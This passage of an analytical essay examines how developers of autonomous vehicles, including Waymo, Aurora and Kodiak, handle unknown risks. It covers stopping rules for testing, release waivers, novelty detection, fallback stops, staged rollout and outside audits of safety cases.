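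STPA produces a list of dangerous situations and safety requirements, but no estimate of how many are missing. The list also goes out of date when the software changes. Waymo's school bus fault came from an interaction between old features and a new prediction method. STPA is designed to find such interactions, but the company hasn't said whether it repeated the analysis for that release.

End-to-end driving models may be harder to analyse, because a single network replaces the separate parts whose interactions engineers normally examine. *UniSTPA* (2025) finds that earlier studies mostly covered individual parts of conventional systems, and attempts to extend the method to end-to-end models. Engineers can still treat the whole network as one controller and ask when its steering or braking would be dangerous.

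### When to stop testing

*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues) reports that experts at a 2024 seminar listed when to stop testing as an open question. One reasonable rule is to stop when new kinds of dangerous failure have become rare enough. If the developer can accept one new kind per 10 million miles, the zero-failure rule requires about 30 million miles without a new kind to give 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that.

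Restarting the count after each new kind of failure weakens this rule. Suppose repairs achieve nothing, and new kinds of failure keep appearing every 10 million miles on average. Each restart then has a 5% chance of producing a clean run of 30 million miles. After ten restarts, there is about a 40% chance that at least one run was clean, even though the car is no safer. The developer should instead set the total distance in advance, along with the number of new kinds of failure it will allow. For example, one new kind in 47 million miles gives the same confidence as none in 30 million.

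The rate of new failures can also fall because the testing has become easier. A team that moves its cars from city centres to quiet suburbs will probably find fewer new kinds of failure per mile. The test conditions therefore have to stay as difficult as those the car will drive in, and the team has to keep searching for failures as thoroughly as before.

### Deciding in advance what would delay a launch

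A stopping rule or test threshold is much weaker if managers can change it after seeing the results. Suppose a release has to meet ten criteria. A safe car has a 99% chance of meeting each one, and an unsafe car has an 80% chance. This is what happens if managers may waive any two failures:

| | No waivers | Up to two failures waived |
|---|---|---|
| Safe cars approved | 90% | almost 100% |
| Unsafe cars approved | 11% | 68% |
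| Likelihood ratio of approval | 8.4 | 1.5 |

Together, the waivers turn a useful review into one that approves most unsafe cars, even though each waiver may seem reasonable because a safe car sometimes fails one criterion.

Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation and has a formal process for approving them, according to Favarò and colleagues. Aurora decides early what evidence each claim in its safety case will need, which its *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* calls a "definition of done". Separate staff then judge whether the evidence is good enough and can ask for more. These are sensible ways to prevent the threshold from being moved.

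Both companies leave room for judgement. At Waymo, no criterion automatically blocks a release, although Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has blocked one. If an Aurora truck fails a requirement, the company's Safety Review Board can accept the risk. Some discretion is unavoidable, since a failed requirement may be trivial or badly written. A company could still publish how many failures it accepted and have someone outside the launch team approve each one.

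Progress figures can mislead people about how close a car is to being safe. In October 2024, Aurora put its progress towards completing its safety case at 97% and planned to launch in April 2025. Kodiak, another driverless truck company, announced 93% readiness in September 2026 and a long-haul launch by the end of the year (Kodiak, 2026). By the end of October it had reached 99%, according to 中财网's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026). Both companies promised not to start driverless highway service until the safety case was complete. The hardest claims may be the last to close, so finishing 99% of the work may remove less than 99% of the risk. Announcing the launch date first also puts pressure on whoever judges those claims.

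### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

Some unforeseen situations will get past all of these methods, so the car has to handle them on the road. In one approach, called novelty detection, software estimates how much a scene differs from the training data and makes the car drive more cautiously when the difference is large.

False alarms make novelty detection difficult. Suppose a car checks for novelty three times per mile and meets a dangerous unfamiliar scene once every 10,000 miles. Even a detector that flags 95% of such scenes and only 1% of ordinary ones would raise about 300 false alarms for every real one. A car that stopped each time would itself be a hazard. To limit false alarms to one per 1,000 miles, engineers would need a detector that flags only one in 3,000 ordinary scenes, and they might have to let it miss more of the dangerous ones.

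Engineers can test a novelty detector by removing something from the training data, such as all articulated buses, and measuring how often the detector flags them. They also have to report how often it flags ordinary traffic, because a detector that flagged everything would also catch every bus. This test covers only the kinds of novelty that engineers thought to remove. A detector can also miss a new situation made of familiar things, like a construction worker holding a stop sign, if the software's internal description of the scene leaves out what makes it different.

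A simpler check looks for contradictions in how the software interprets the car's surroundings. Troubitsyna and colleagues mention checking whether objects behave consistently over time. In Tempe, a monitor could have slowed the car when the Uber software kept reclassifying the woman, without having to identify her itself. The seminar's participants warned that such monitors could restrict the car too much, and that engineers have to decide which to trust when the monitor and the driving software conflict.

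A car may also be able to avoid an object without recognising it. Aurora expects its trucks to steer around a helicopter that has landed on the highway, because they can track objects of unknown type. Aurora also says its trucks have several ways to detect that they have left their operational design domain (ODD), but it gives no detection or false-alarm rates for these methods.

### When stopping is dangerous

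Slowing down is usually the best first response. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that slows from 40 mph to 20 needs a quarter of the distance to stop. Slowing down also gives the software more time to identify what is ahead and a remote assistant more time to answer.

Stopping completely can create a new danger. A car that stops in a freeway lane could be hit from behind, and one that stops outside a fire station could delay a fire engine. Waymo therefore treats improper stops as a separate risk. Favarò and colleagues say the company sets target rates for these stops, with separate attention to high-speed roads and delays to other traffic, and estimates how many collisions the stops might cause.

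Aurora tries to keep its trucks from stopping on the shoulder of a busy freeway. A truck with a fault heads for a chosen spot just off the highway, such as on a frontage road, if it can still get there safely. Backup brakes, steering and computers are meant to make this possible. They protect against broken parts, but a second computer won't help if both run software that interprets the scene incorrectly.

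After a collision, Aurora's trucks stop and lock themselves in place, which should prevent them from dragging someone as a Cruise car did. But a locked truck in a fast lane may be hit by the next vehicle. A car should stay stopped behind a school bus, but doing so in rising flood water could be fatal. No single response is safe in every unexpected situation, so developers have to test the fallback response in the places where the car might use it, including after failures that leave the software without a reliable estimate of the car's position.

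### Narrow limits, small stages and quick withdrawal

A narrow ODD reduces the number of unexpected situations a vehicle can meet. Aurora planned to launch on one route, between Dallas and Houston, and only in sustained winds of up to 25 mph. It doesn't send its trucks out when roads are icy. This kind of limit is easy to enforce because staff can check a wind forecast without relying on the truck's software. But a developer can exclude only hazards it can describe, and an unforeseen hazard may well occur within the limits.

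Staged release limits how many people a hidden fault can reach. Suppose a fleet drives 600,000 miles a day, and a new release makes a dangerous manoeuvre every 10,000 miles on average and injures someone every million. If the company installs it on 1% of the cars for five days, those cars will drive 30,000 miles, with a 95% chance of making the manoeuvre at least once and only a 3% chance of injuring someone. If every car gets the release at once, the fleet will injure about three people in the same five days.

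This works only if someone notices the manoeuvre and the small group of cars meets the dangerous situation. A trial during the school holidays would not show how the cars behave around school buses. Aurora planned to begin with one truck, first empty and then carrying freight, which keeps exposure low but makes rare faults very unlikely to appear. Kodiak's trucks have done about 58,000 hours of paid driverless work in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico. They run at low speed, so this is weak evidence about how a truck would perform on an interstate.

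The company also needs to withdraw a bad release quickly. Waymo's fleet drove more than 12 million miles in the 44 days between the first known school bus event and the start of the repair. At that rate, returning to the previous version within a day would have limited the public's exposure to about 300,000 miles. The previous version may have faults too, so engineers have to check that going back to it is safe, preferably before they need to.

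### Is staged release an experiment on the public?

A company that launches a driverless car in stages because it doesn't know how the car will fail is using pedestrians and other drivers to find out, and unlike the passengers, they didn't choose to be involved. Participants in the 2024 seminar discussed a common version of this practice. A company drives some distance with a safety driver and no crash, treats this as evidence that the car is safe, then continues without the driver and adds those miles to the total. Some participants thought driverless operation was necessary to show that the car could do without a driver. Others thought it was mainly marketing, and that a safety driver should be present while a company is still building confidence in the car.

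Crash-free miles alone justify only very small increases in driving. If we assume at the start that all crash rates are equally likely, a car that has driven a million miles without a crash has a 50% chance of driving another million without one, and a 91% chance of driving another 100,000. A company that excuses some crashes as freak events, or as fixed in the next version, can't rely even on those figures.

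Test miles can't establish a new car's death rate before launch. *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) gives the best answer to this problem. It would allow a launch if the car is safe as far as anyone can measure and its developers have met strict engineering standards, learn from what happens on the road, and are open about safety. The paper accepts that some uncertainty is unavoidable, but holds that a company must earn the right to expose people to it.

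This is a reply to people who demand proof before any launch, but only a partial reply to those who would keep the safety driver for longer, since supervised driving also produces road data and usually does so more safely. The case for removing the driver is stronger once the software rarely makes mistakes, because an inattentive driver then adds little protection. But a driver can still deal with slow failures, such as a car wandering through a construction zone.

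Medical trials expose people to uncertain risks too, but patients consent, and an independent committee can often stop the trial. Pedestrians can't give that consent, so it matters more that someone independent can stop the testing. Before each stage, a developer could tell the regulator how many miles it will drive, which events it will count, and what result would stop the expansion. The regulator could then enforce that limit without waiting for someone to get hurt. Staged release without such a limit is much harder to defend, because the company can decide after each failure that it wasn't serious enough to stop.

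### How Waymo, Aurora and Kodiak treat unknown risk

Waymo, Aurora and Kodiak all say they look for risks they don't yet know about, but outsiders can check only some of their claims.

Waymo tracks how fast it discovers new high-injury scenarios, and it considers how new each bug is and the worst harm it could plausibly cause. The team that writes the safety case is separate from the people who run the safety methods, and another internal reviewer checks for bias. These are good practices, but Waymo doesn't publish its discovery rate, and all of these reviewers work for the company. Outsiders can check its crash record much more easily than its estimate of what remains unknown.

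Aurora combines analysis, simulation and track tests to search for unknown dangers. It gives the example of a developer who never considered that a truck might carry windmill blades. It also tests how its software responds to pedestrians lying on the road, whom its trucks rarely meet in traffic. Between 2018 and 2022, 29 fatal crashes on Aurora's Dallas–Houston route were caused by a driver whom its software could have replaced. In simulation, the software avoided all 29. Like Waymo's similar study, this can't show what new mistakes the software would make.

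Aurora has gone further than the others in one respect, by paying an outside firm, Edge Case, to review its safety case. Edge Case spent three months on the audit in 2026 and chose which claims to examine. It found the safety case well structured and backed by evidence. But Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, although Edge Case says he has no influence over its reports. The announcement also doesn't give the number of claims sampled. If the auditors had checked 60 at random and found nothing wrong, up to 5% of all the claims could still be unsound. The audit took place after Aurora had begun driverless service, so it couldn't have delayed the launch.

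*Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns*, by Kelly Smith, describes how Kodiak tries to estimate the risk. For each situation, a model multiplies how often a truck meets it by the chance of a collision and the likely severity. Suppose a truck meets a stalled vehicle every 5,000 miles, hits one in 100,000 of them, and injures someone in a fifth of those collisions. That situation would cause one injury every 2.5 billion miles. The model adds up the risks from all situations and compares the total with human drivers. If there is little evidence about a situation, the estimated risk goes up, which gives engineers a reason to test it.

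A model like this can include only situations that somebody has put into it. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, warn that such models systematically underestimate risk for this reason, and that the known causes of accidents may be a small fraction of the total in a new system. Missing evidence can count against Kodiak's trucks only for situations in the model. The company uses an adversarial search tool called BreakPoint to find more situations to add. Smith says it took minutes to find a fault in how the trucks judged the speed of stalled vehicles, and that the fault would have taken tens of thousands of miles to appear on the road. The time saved is useful, but ordinary road testing would probably have revealed a fault that common, so the example doesn't show that BreakPoint can find faults that occur once in 100 million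 miles.

Smith doesn't give the model's results, so outsiders can't compare them with what happens on the road. Kodiak could publish its predictions before its first driverless long-haul trip. Checking a predicted death rate would take hundreds of millions of miles, but a prediction of how often the trucks will brake hard could be proved wrong within weeks.
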